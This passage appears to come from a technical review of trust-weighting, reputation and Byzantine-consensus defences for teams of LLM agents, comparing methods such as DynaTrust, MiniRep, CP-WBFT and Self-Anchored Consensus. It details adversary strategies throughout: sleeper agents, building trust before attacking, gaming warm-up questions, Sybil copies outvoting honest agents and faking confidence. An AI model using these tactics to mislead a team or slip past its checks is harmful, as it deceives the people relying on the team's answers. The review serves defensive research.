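These scores also count every round equally, so an adversary can be honest on easy or unimportant questions and save its attack for one that matters. No forgetting factor can fix this. An adversary that is about to leave also has little reason to protect its reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. In the paper's own simulated market, GPT-4o agents acted as buyers and sellers, and the sellers exploited the weaknesses of a system based on reputation alone. Deception fell when sellers could put down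 a deposit that they would lose, whatever their record, if a buyer proved their claim false.

### Trust that freezes too early

Abedini and colleagues kept each agent's trust weight fixed after the ten warm-up questions. This worked well against an adversary that was hostile throughout. They then tested an adversary that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered them correctly. The table shows the share of honest agents that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. In the last column, the system also updated the weights after a random 20% of the later questions. The column without weights comes from the original adversary, which had no warm-up to exploit.

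| Model | No weights | Fixed after warm-up | Warm-up and later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Fixed weights made all five models more vulnerable than no weights did. GPT-OSS 120B went from the most resistant to the least. The prompt probably contributed, since it told agents to rank their peers by trust and follow the most trusted ones instead of the majority.

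Later updates undid much of the harm, and Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates eventually identify the attacker and reduce its weight. That may be true over a long enough run, but over these questions the weights helped only the teams using Ministral and Qwen3, and left teams using the other three models worse off than with no weights.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinion change helps explain why. Suppose four honest agents each got seven of the ten warm-up questions right, while the adversary got all ten. Each agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so each honest agent gets 0.49 and the adversary gets 1.0. The adversary then has 34% of the total weight, up from 20% in the earlier example with equal weights. If the honest agents are as attached to their first opinion as they were in that example ($\gamma$ = 0.1), their confidence in the correct answer eventually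 settles at 0.25 instead of 0.36.

Trust weights also have limits in the model. If the honest agents have no attachment to their first opinion ($\gamma$ = 0), an adversary that never changes its mind will eventually win them all over, as long as its weight is above zero. A low weight only delays this. After ten rounds, the honest agents' confidence would be 0.60 if the adversary had 5% of the weight and 0.11 if it had 20%. Weights also don't help in the model when a hostile agent is at the centre of a star-shaped team, because the outer agents hear from nobody else.

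Random updates can also miss an adversary that attacks rarely. If the system checks 20% of questions and an adversary attacks on only three, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of those three is checked. The updates grade only the answers that agents give before the discussion, so they would also miss an adversary that starts with the correct answer and argues for a wrong one later.

### Trust that falls fast and recovers slowly

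Another option is to weight bad behaviour more heavily than good. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this to defend against sleeper agents, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

DynaTrust screens the instructions that agents send one another, instead of weighting their answers to a question. A small model lets through anything clearly safe. The rest goes to a jury of agents with relevant expertise and high trust, and each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust and its stated confidence. The result updates the sender's trust, which is $g/(g+b)$. A safe instruction adds $\omega$ to $g$, and an unsafe one adds $\omega\Psi$ to $b$. $\omega$ is larger for more critical tasks, and $\Psi$ is the extra penalty for unsafe behaviour, set well above 1.

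For illustration, suppose $\omega$ = 1, $\Psi$ = 10 and both counts start at 1. After 90 safe instructions, a single unsafe one lowers trust from 0.99 to 0.89, the same drop that ten bad rounds cause under ordinary Beta reputation. The agent would need another 910 safe instructions to get back to 0.99. Even so, an agent with 90 safe instructions would have to send 22 unsafe ones before its trust fell below 0.3, the level at which DynaTrust removes it. A heavy penalty lowers trust faster, but a long good record still protects the agent if the system never discounts it.

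In a 100-turn demonstration that included 20 attacks, trust in the hostile agent dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. It fell below 0.3 only at turn 69, after which DynaTrust replaced the agent with a fresh copy that had the same role but none of its memory. The jury can block individual instructions before an agent is removed, so a slow removal doesn't leave the team undefended. Replacement should work if the problem was in the memory, but a copy of a model trained to misbehave would presumably have the same fault.

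The main tests covered four agent frameworks and five models, with one attack for every five ordinary programming tasks. DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence. A stricter version of DynaTrust that isolated an agent after one failed check blocked 94.8%. But it wrongly flagged 15.3% of the harmless tasks, and the team completed 66.5% of them. With the standard version, those figures were 2.2% and 84.9%.

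When Li and colleagues ran the system without its trust history, the share of attacks blocked fell from about 92% to 80% and false alarms rose from about 2% to 7%, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. Most of the protection therefore came from screening the instructions themselves.

Most of the jury has to be honest for the defence to work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of hostile agents could dominate one area of expertise and approve one another's instructions.

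### Many identities, one controller

A single adversary can create such a group by itself. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* describes how one party with many identities can take over a system that relies on many independent participants. It shows that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Certification is also difficult. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority must ensure that each participant has only one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check.

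Agents make the problem worse, since anyone can start another copy of a model under a different name. The copies can outvote honest agents, vouch for one another, or replace an identity with a bad record. In the earlier example with forgetting, the attacker's score was 0.37 after ten bad rounds. A new identity would start at 0.50, so the attacker would gain by abandoning the old one. The attacker would gain even more in DynaTrust, where every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0. Starting newcomers at a low score removes this incentive, but honest newcomers would have little influence at first.

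Zhang and colleagues address the copies directly in MiniRep, which they published in September 2026. Agents built on the same model form a group, and the group's total weight has a limit. If the group has $m$ members and the largest individual weight is $p$, the limit is

$$p\left[1 + 0.15\left(\sqrt{m} - 1\right)\right]$$

Three agents with a weight of 1 each therefore count for 1.11 together instead of 3, and ten count for 1.32. Suppose three hostile copies of one model, each with a weight of 1, face two honest agents built on different models, each with a weight of 0.8. The hostile side wins by 3 to 1.6 without the cap, but the honest side wins by 1.6 to 1.11 with it.

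The cap also applies to honest copies. Three honest copies of the best model would together count for 1.11, so two hostile agents on different models could outvote them with a weight of 0.6 each. By the formula for effective votes, three agents are worth 1.11 independent ones only if their errors have a correlation of about 0.85. The study of shop labelling found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family, so the cap may discard some real evidence when nobody is hostile. It makes more sense against an adversary, which can make its copies agree perfectly.

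The system also needs a record of which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information and that agents keep the same identity over time. An adversary could get around the cap by using several models or by registering its agents falsely.

### Checking the answer as well as the record

The rest of MiniRep's design deals with agents that build up trust and then attack. MiniRep rates each new answer before the team decides, so a good record can't guarantee influence.

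A fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether an answer is correct. MiniRep combines this estimate with how much the other agents agree with the answer, giving the estimate about three quarters of the weight. A second, much smaller network checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. MiniRep can block an answer that looks both wrong and suspicious.

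It then multiplies the agent's historical weight by

$$e^{3(q - q_{\text{med}}) - 8r}$$

where $q$ is the quality of the current answer, $q_{\text{med}}$ is the median quality on that question and $r$ is the risk. An answer 0.2 below the median with no sign of risk keeps 55% of its author's usual weight. A blocked answer has a risk of at least 0.9 and a further penalty of 0.01, so an agent with a perfect record and an answer of median quality would keep less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight.

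After the decision, MiniRep updates a long-term average of each agent's quality and a recent one. The recent average moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. If that average is 0.80 and the next answer is rated 0.20, it falls to 0.62. An answer rated 0.80 then raises it only to 0.63. A blocked agent also carries a penalty for at least the next three tasks.

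Zhang and colleagues tested teams of ten agents, three of them hostile, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: MATH, a programming benchmark called HumanEval Pro, and GoEmotions, in which agents label the emotions in short texts. They used seven kinds of attack:

- In three of them, the hostile agents worked together. They gave the same random wrong answer, the wrong answer likely to do most damage, or different arguments for one wrong conclusion.
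- In two, the agents behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking, either all together or with only some of them active at a time.
- In the other two, an agent took an honest answer and changed one arithmetic operation or one boundary value.

Combined with four mixes of strong and weak models and four ways of choosing the hostile agents, this made 112 conditions per dataset. The agents never discussed their answers, and every method used the same saved answers. The table shows average scores in percent. The emotion score includes partial credit for overlapping labels.

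| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attack | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attack | Emotions, no attack | Emotions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 59.25 | 43.75 | 79.50 | 51.75 | 36.42 | 27.89 |
| Average of past quality | 54.75 | 53.85 | 77.50 | 74.69 | 35.81 | 34.14 |
| Beta reputation | 55.25 | 54.37 | 76.75 | 73.87 | 35.89 | 34.87 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 | 76.50 | 77.92 | 35.32 | 28.53 |
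| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 77.75 | 78.15 | 34.42 | 33.94 |

MiniRep's clearest success was on MATH, where it beat the best alternative by 7.6 points under attack and won outright in 84 of the 112 conditions. It had no advantage in teams of only weaker models, scoring 35.7% against 36.0% for Beta reputation. On HumanEval Pro, its lead over EigenTrust, a method first designed for file-sharing networks, was too small to be meaningful. On the emotion score, it did slightly worse than Beta reputation, although it led when only an exact match counted (21.2% against 19.6%). The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than 112 separate experiments.

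The simplest history-based method (second row) weights agents by a moving average of their past quality and uses the best seven. On MATH, it scored 4.5 points lower than an equal vote when no agents were hostile and 10.1 points higher when three were. Much of the loss came from using fewer agents, since an equal vote among seven random agents also scored 3 points lower than one among all ten. The method would beat an equal vote on average only if attacks occurred more than about 31% of the time. On HumanEval Pro, the threshold is only 8% because attacks damaged the equal vote far more there.

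It is harder to tell how much of MiniRep's own advantage comes from reputation. The ratings of current answers probably explain most of it, because its lead on MATH was almost as large when there were no adversaries to remember, and the methods that used only history then did worse than an equal vote. All the methods that kept a history received these ratings too, but only after the team had decided. Giving the equal vote the same ratings before the team decides would show what the history adds.

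MiniRep also seems to work more by grading answers than by identifying attackers. On MATH, its combined detector flagged only about 35% of hostile answers, while the small model rated 98% of them as low quality. The small model gave the same rating to about 45% of the other answers, some of which were honest mistakes. Its ratings carried over to the two attacks that alter an honest answer, which it had not trained on. MiniRep scored 61.0% and 62.4% against them on MATH.

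### How much a built-up reputation was worth

The choice of weights also mattered in tests on HumanEval Pro where agents turned hostile after 30 tasks. The teams had seven agents built on strong models and three built on weak ones. TrueSkill is a rating system from online games.

| Method | No attack | Strong agents turn hostile | Weak agents turn hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 83% | 45% | 48% |
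| Beta reputation | 79% | 75% | 80% |
| TrueSkill | 77% | 51% | 79% |
| MiniRep | 79% | 81% | 81% |

TrueSkill worked well when weak agents turned hostile but lost 26 points when strong ones did. An exponential function converted its ratings into weights, so a highly rated agent could count for many times as much as the others. Beta reputation lost only 4 points. Its scores stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much influence an agent can gain from a good record.

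But thirty tasks is a fairly short time to build trust. Without forgetting, an agent with 30 good rounds falls below 0.75 after 10 bad ones, while an agent with 90 good rounds takes 30 bad rounds to do so. A more patient adversary would probably have done more damage to Beta reputation than the adversaries in this test did. They were also outnumbered seven to three, so the results don't show what would happen if most of a team built trust and then turned against the rest.

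### Separate scores for separate subjects

An adversary may also earn trust in one subject and use it in another. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that decides between conflicting claims that agents write to a shared memory. The system prevents trust from carrying over by keeping a separate score for each subject, so an agent with an excellent record in programming still starts at a neutral 0.5 the first time it makes a medical claim.

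Scores also drift back towards 0.5 when an agent is inactive, covering half the distance every 30 days. After 30 inactive days, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.3, so a distrusted agent can recover part of its reputation by waiting.

For high-stakes decisions, the system uses a cautious estimate of accuracy called the Wilson lower bound. If an agent has been right in $k$ of $n$ cases, the bound is

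$$\frac{1}{n + z^2}\left[k + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right]$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for a 95% interval. An agent that has been right 9 times out of 10 gets 0.60, while one that has been right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.83. A short run of good behaviour therefore earns less trust than a long one, which makes new identities less useful to an attacker.

In a synthetic test of conflicting claims, trust scores made the system more accurate and helped it decide more cases. The full system decided 57.7% of the cases and was right in 69.2% of those. With every agent's trust fixed at 0.5, it decided only 32.6% and was right in 63.2% of those.

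The Wilson bound would not have stopped the attack on the warm-up questions, because it protects a team from trusting a short record over a long one, and every agent's record was equally short. An attacker with ten correct answers out of ten would score 0.72 instead of 1.0, but an honest agent with seven would drop from 0.70 to 0.40. The attacker would then have 1.8 times the honest agent's score, up from 1.4 times.

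## What other ways are there to decide whom to trust?

Other systems weight an agent by its peers' ratings, its own confidence, the scores of separate evaluators, the judgment of whoever receives its answer, or its past answers. Most still need a majority of honest agents. Two reportedly succeed when most agents are bad. In one, the bad agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the other, the agent using the method has to know enough to recognise which of its peers' past answers were right.

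### Byzantine consensus

Byzantine consensus lets a group of computers reach the same decision even if some of them fail or send false information. It grew out of a problem that Leslie Lamport and colleagues posed in 1982, in which generals must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors. In the classical setting, a group needs at least $3f + 1$ participants to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so a group of four can tolerate one.

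Suppose four computers vote and one of them may be faulty. The faulty one may never reply, so the others can't wait for more than three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member won't back two different decisions, so the computers can't reach both. With only three computers, they could wait for only two votes, and two groups of two may share only the faulty computer, which could back a different decision in each group. Fewer than four computers can be enough if messages are signed and delays have a known limit.

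These protocols guarantee agreement, but not that the agreed answer is correct. If four honest agents misread a contract the same way, the protocol will record their mistake. This matters less for the databases the method was designed for, because honest computers that run the same operation on the same data get the same result. Honest language models can give different answers to the same question, or the same answer in different words. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes this variability as a key challenge for any system that feeds model output into automatic contracts on a blockchain.

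Honest mistakes also count toward the number of faults a system can tolerate. If seven honest agents are each independently wrong 20% of the time, more than two will be wrong on about 15% of questions, which exceeds the classical limit even without a hostile agent.

### Ratings from peers

Weighted Byzantine fault tolerance gives better agents more voting power. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the agent that receives a user's question becomes the leader and proposes its own answer. Every other agent writes an answer too, and votes for the leader's unless its own is better. The proposal passes if the votes for it carry more than two-thirds of the total weight, and a second vote then confirms it.

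The leader, agent $i$, gives agent $j$ the weight

$$W_{ij} = \alpha \frac{Q_{ij}}{\sum_k Q_{ik}} + \beta \frac{T_{ij}}{\sum_k T_{ik}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $Q$ is a rating of answer quality and $T$ is a rating of trustworthiness, both based on the previous round. An agent with 20% of the total quality and 10% of the total trust gets 15% of the weight if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. Since the leader sets these weights, a hostile leader could favour its allies unless other agents check the calculation.

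The formal guarantee covers at most $f$ faulty agents out of $3f + 1$, as in the classical setting. The proof also assumes that those $f$ agents together hold no more weight than they would if all agents were weighted equally, which may not be true when weights differ. In a test with ten models, the quality weights ranged from 0.027 to 0.206, and the top two models, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, together held 38% of the weight. By those weights alone, two hostile agents could block every decision, whereas ten equally weighted voters could tolerate three hostile agents.

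Luo and colleagues based the quality weights on ratings by 15 volunteers, but they drew the trust weights from a normal distribution instead of measuring them. Their main result, "consensus security", is the probability that the leader's answer passes the vote, whether or not it is correct. A system that approved everything would score 100%. They approximate this probability as

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2/3 - p}{\sqrt{np\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}}\right)$$

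where $n$ is the number of voters, $p$ is the chance that each approves, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With ten voters and $p$ = 0.5, an answer passes about 15% of the time if the weights are equal and 27% of the time if they have a standard deviation of 0.1. Unequal weights therefore count as more secure here, although all they do is help an answer with only half the voters behind it to pass.

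The volunteers were more satisfied with the weighted network's answers than with those of a single model or a network without the voting system. However, the quality weights came from the same 15 people's ratings on the same set of questions.

### The agent's own confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a method that weights each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it. The method measures confidence in two ways. With the prompt probe, the agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The hidden-state probe reads the model's internal activations as it writes the answer, and a small classifier uses them to estimate whether the answer is right. The classifier is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and it was correct on about 85% of test answers to GSM8K's mathematical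 word problems.

Each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The system then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. If six honest agents support one answer with confidence 0.95 and a liar supports another with confidence 1, the liar's answer wins. If all seven can communicate, the honest agents will have adopted the liar's answer before the system picks.

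Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. With the hidden-state probe, the system answered all ten questions correctly in each of two tests, one on mathematics and one on safety, under every communication structure. In the hardest structure, only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer, but the system still chose it because those two were more confident.

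The six faulty agents were weaker models, such as Llama 3 8B alongside one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They had ordinary instructions to solve the problem, and none was trying to mislead the team. The researchers also picked questions that separated the strong model from the weak one. In the hidden-state tests, exactly one in seven of the first answers was right, which suggests that the strong model was always right and the weak one always wrong. The probe had to identify which of two models had the right answer, which is much easier than resisting six agents that are trying to make the team fail.

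The prompt probe did less well. In a fully connected team, it raised the share of agents with the right answer on the mathematics questions from 70% to 90%. The six "faulty" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time for that share to start at 70%. On the safety questions, the team's final answer was right only 30% of the time.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that CP-WBFT relies on hostile agents to report their confidence honestly. This is true of the prompt probe, but the hidden-state probe doesn't use self-reported confidence, so an agent can't fool it just by claiming to be certain.

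The hidden-state probe instead requires that someone trustworthy can read the activations of every model in the team. Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide activations, and a hostile owner could supply false ones. The tests also didn't include deliberate lies, so it is unclear whether a classifier trained on honest mistakes would recognise one.

### Separate evaluators

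Jo's system, DecentLLMs, divides the agents into workers and evaluators. The workers answer the question separately, and each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. No agent acts as leader, so a hostile agent can't delay the decision by making bad proposals.

The system combines the evaluators' scores with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

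$$s = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert z - A_k \rVert$$

Here $A_k$ is evaluator $k$'s list of five scores for an answer. With only one score per evaluator, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two hostile ones give it 0, the mean is 51 but the median is 80. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

DecentLLMs assumes an honest majority among both workers and evaluators. Jo tested this on one question with eight honest evaluators, adding hostile ones that gave full marks to a hostile worker and zero to everyone else. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, although most evaluators were still honest.

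The use of five separate scores probably explains this failure. Seven identical votes hold the geometric median in place unless the other eight pull it in nearly the same direction. (If each pull is an arrow of length 1, the eight arrows laid end to end must finish more than 7 from where they start.) Honest evaluators that disagree about what is wrong with an answer may pull in directions too different to move the median. A simpler rule, the ordinary median of each answer's total score, would still have chosen a correct answer by 66 to 39. DecentLLMs can therefore fail even with an honest majority if the honest evaluators don't agree closely enough with each other.

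On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. But Jo simulated the voting systems by assuming that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list, and a real leader might have proposed a better one.

Some evaluators, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were also much stronger models than the workers, and the test doesn't show how well these evaluators would have answered the questions themselves. The hostile workers were easy to spot because they inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random.

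### Scores from the receiver

Lee and colleagues let each agent decide how far to trust the others. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent is prompted to solve the problem independently before scoring its own answer and each neighbour's from 0 to 1. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest, with instructions to prefer higher-scoring ones. The process repeats for six rounds.

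Suppose $F$ is 3, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. It discards the three lowest and keeps the 0.6, even though that is also below its own score. If only two answers had scored below 0.7, it would have discarded just those two.

Similar filters in distributed computing discard the highest values as well as the lowest. SAC keeps the high scores because they are supposed to indicate good answers. A convincing wrong answer therefore passes the filter and appears at the top of the agent's list.

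If the network is sufficiently well connected and no reliable agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours, an agent is guaranteed to keep only answers that it scored at least as high as its lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. Because this guarantee is about scores, it too helps only as far as the agent can tell right answers from wrong ones. The connection requirement also limits $F$ to less than half the team, which is at most three agents in a team of seven.

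The table shows results for fully connected teams of seven agents, four of which used the strong model. In the first three teams, the other three agents were one hostile agent and two honest agents built on a weaker model. In the last team, all three were hostile. CP-WBFT used the same kind of self-reported confidence as the prompt probe, and the hostile agents always reported a confidence of 1. The team columns show how often a majority vote among the honest agents was right after the discussion.

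| Benchmark | Strong model | Team with CP-WBFT | Team with SAC | Strong agents before SAC | Strong agents after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 49.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 78% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83% | 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 93% |

As the objection predicts, one lying agent in seven was enough to ruin CP-WBFT by claiming false confidence. SAC prevented most of that damage. But in all four tests the strong agents were slightly less accurate after using SAC, so they would have done better to ignore the other agents. SAC did help the strong agents in tests with smaller open models, where it raised their accuracy from 68% to 72% on a larger set of mathematics problems.

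A majority vote would have been a stronger baseline than CP-WBFT. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents started with the right answer to every problem. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a vote on the first answers would have been right every time, while SAC was right 93.3% of the time after six rounds. SAC also needs 91 model calls per question for a team of seven, compared with seven for the vote.

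The attack was a weak test of the receivers' judgment because each hostile agent sent an answer that a weaker model had given to an unrelated question. A receiver that could solve the problem would usually have noticed that the answer did not fit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of hostile behaviour, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong.

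### Judging peers by their past answers

An agent that can't solve a question may still know which of its peers did well on earlier ones. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Epistemic Context Learning* (ECL). In the first stage, the agent sees only past questions and each peer's answers to them, and describes how reliable each peer seems. In the second stage, it sees the new question, the peers' new answers and its description of the peers, and then answers the question.

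The two stages are separate because models otherwise tend to ignore the history. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with the history and the new question in one prompt. One of its peers was always right and the other was always wrong. They then swapped the peers' behaviour on the final question. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so the model had mostly been judging the new answers and their reasoning. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%.

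The main tests used four peers and five past questions. In the hostile version, one peer always defended the correct answer and the other three always argued for wrong ones. The history did not mark which answers were right, so the agent had to work that out.

On 90 MMLU-Pro questions, with the peers' reasoning hidden, ECL raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 87.8% alone to 96.7%, and a specially trained Qwen3 4B's from 70.0% to 82.2%. With the same peers but no history, the models scored 91.1% and 70.0%. The most capable models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. The gains were less consistent on 40 harder science questions, where Qwen3 8B scored 50.0% with ECL and 52.5% alone, a difference of one question.

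ECL can work against a hostile majority because the agent's own knowledge provides evidence independent of the votes. In this test, only one peer ever answers correctly, so the agent can identify it from a single past question whose answer it is sure of. An agent that knew the answers to 30% of such questions would know at least one of the five past answers 83% of the time (1 - 0.7⁵). Real peers would be harder to tell apart, since honest ones make mistakes and hostile ones can answer some questions correctly.

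The method also assumes that the reliable peer stays reliable. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' behaviour on the final question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with ECL fell by more than 40%. This shows that the model was using the peers' history, but an adversary with a good record would exploit that reliance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to future work.

### Checking each message

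A system can also judge the message without considering who sent it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores each message for six kinds of problem: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. A separate model reads the message, and six small classifiers estimate the chance of each problem from the model's attention pattern, which is how strongly it draws on different parts of the text. The system blocks a message if any of the six estimates is above its threshold.

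He et al. trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had only one kind of problem. On messages held back from training, the attention patterns separated good from bad more clearly than GPT-4o's scores did. The system also records each agent's violations, so it can isolate repeat offenders. Like MiniRep, it checks new content even when the sender has a good record. But the factual classifier alone would have to catch a message that is fluent, relevant and logical but contains one false claim.

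### Comparing the assumptions

Comparing claims about hostile majorities requires knowing what each method relies on instead of an honest majority. CP-WBFT's result with six faulty agents out of seven depends on confidence scores that nobody has faked. ECL's result with three hostile peers out of four depends on a history that shows the peers' true behaviour and an agent able to read it. Credibility scoring's result with three adversaries out of five depends on a judge that usually has the correct answer.

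The table lists what each method needs during use, except where an entry mentions training. Here, a "trusted evaluator" is any model whose judgment of the answers or agents the method accepts without checking.

| Method | Correct answers | History | Honest confidence | Honest majority | Trusted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Byzantine fault tolerance | No | Yes | No | Yes, over two-thirds of the agents and of the weight | The leader, which sets the weights |
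| CP-WBFT, prompt probe | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| CP-WBFT, hidden-state probe | For training | No | No, but needs genuine activations | No | The probe |
| DecentLLMs | No | No | No | Yes, among workers and evaluators | Most of the evaluators |
| SAC | No | No | No | Yes, through the limit $F$ | Each agent, for itself |
| ECL | For training small models | Yes | No | No, but needs one reliable peer | The agent using it |
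| Message checks | Labelled messages for training | Optional | No | No | The model that reads the messages |
| Credibility scoring | Usually, while learning the scores | Yes | No | No | The LLM judge |
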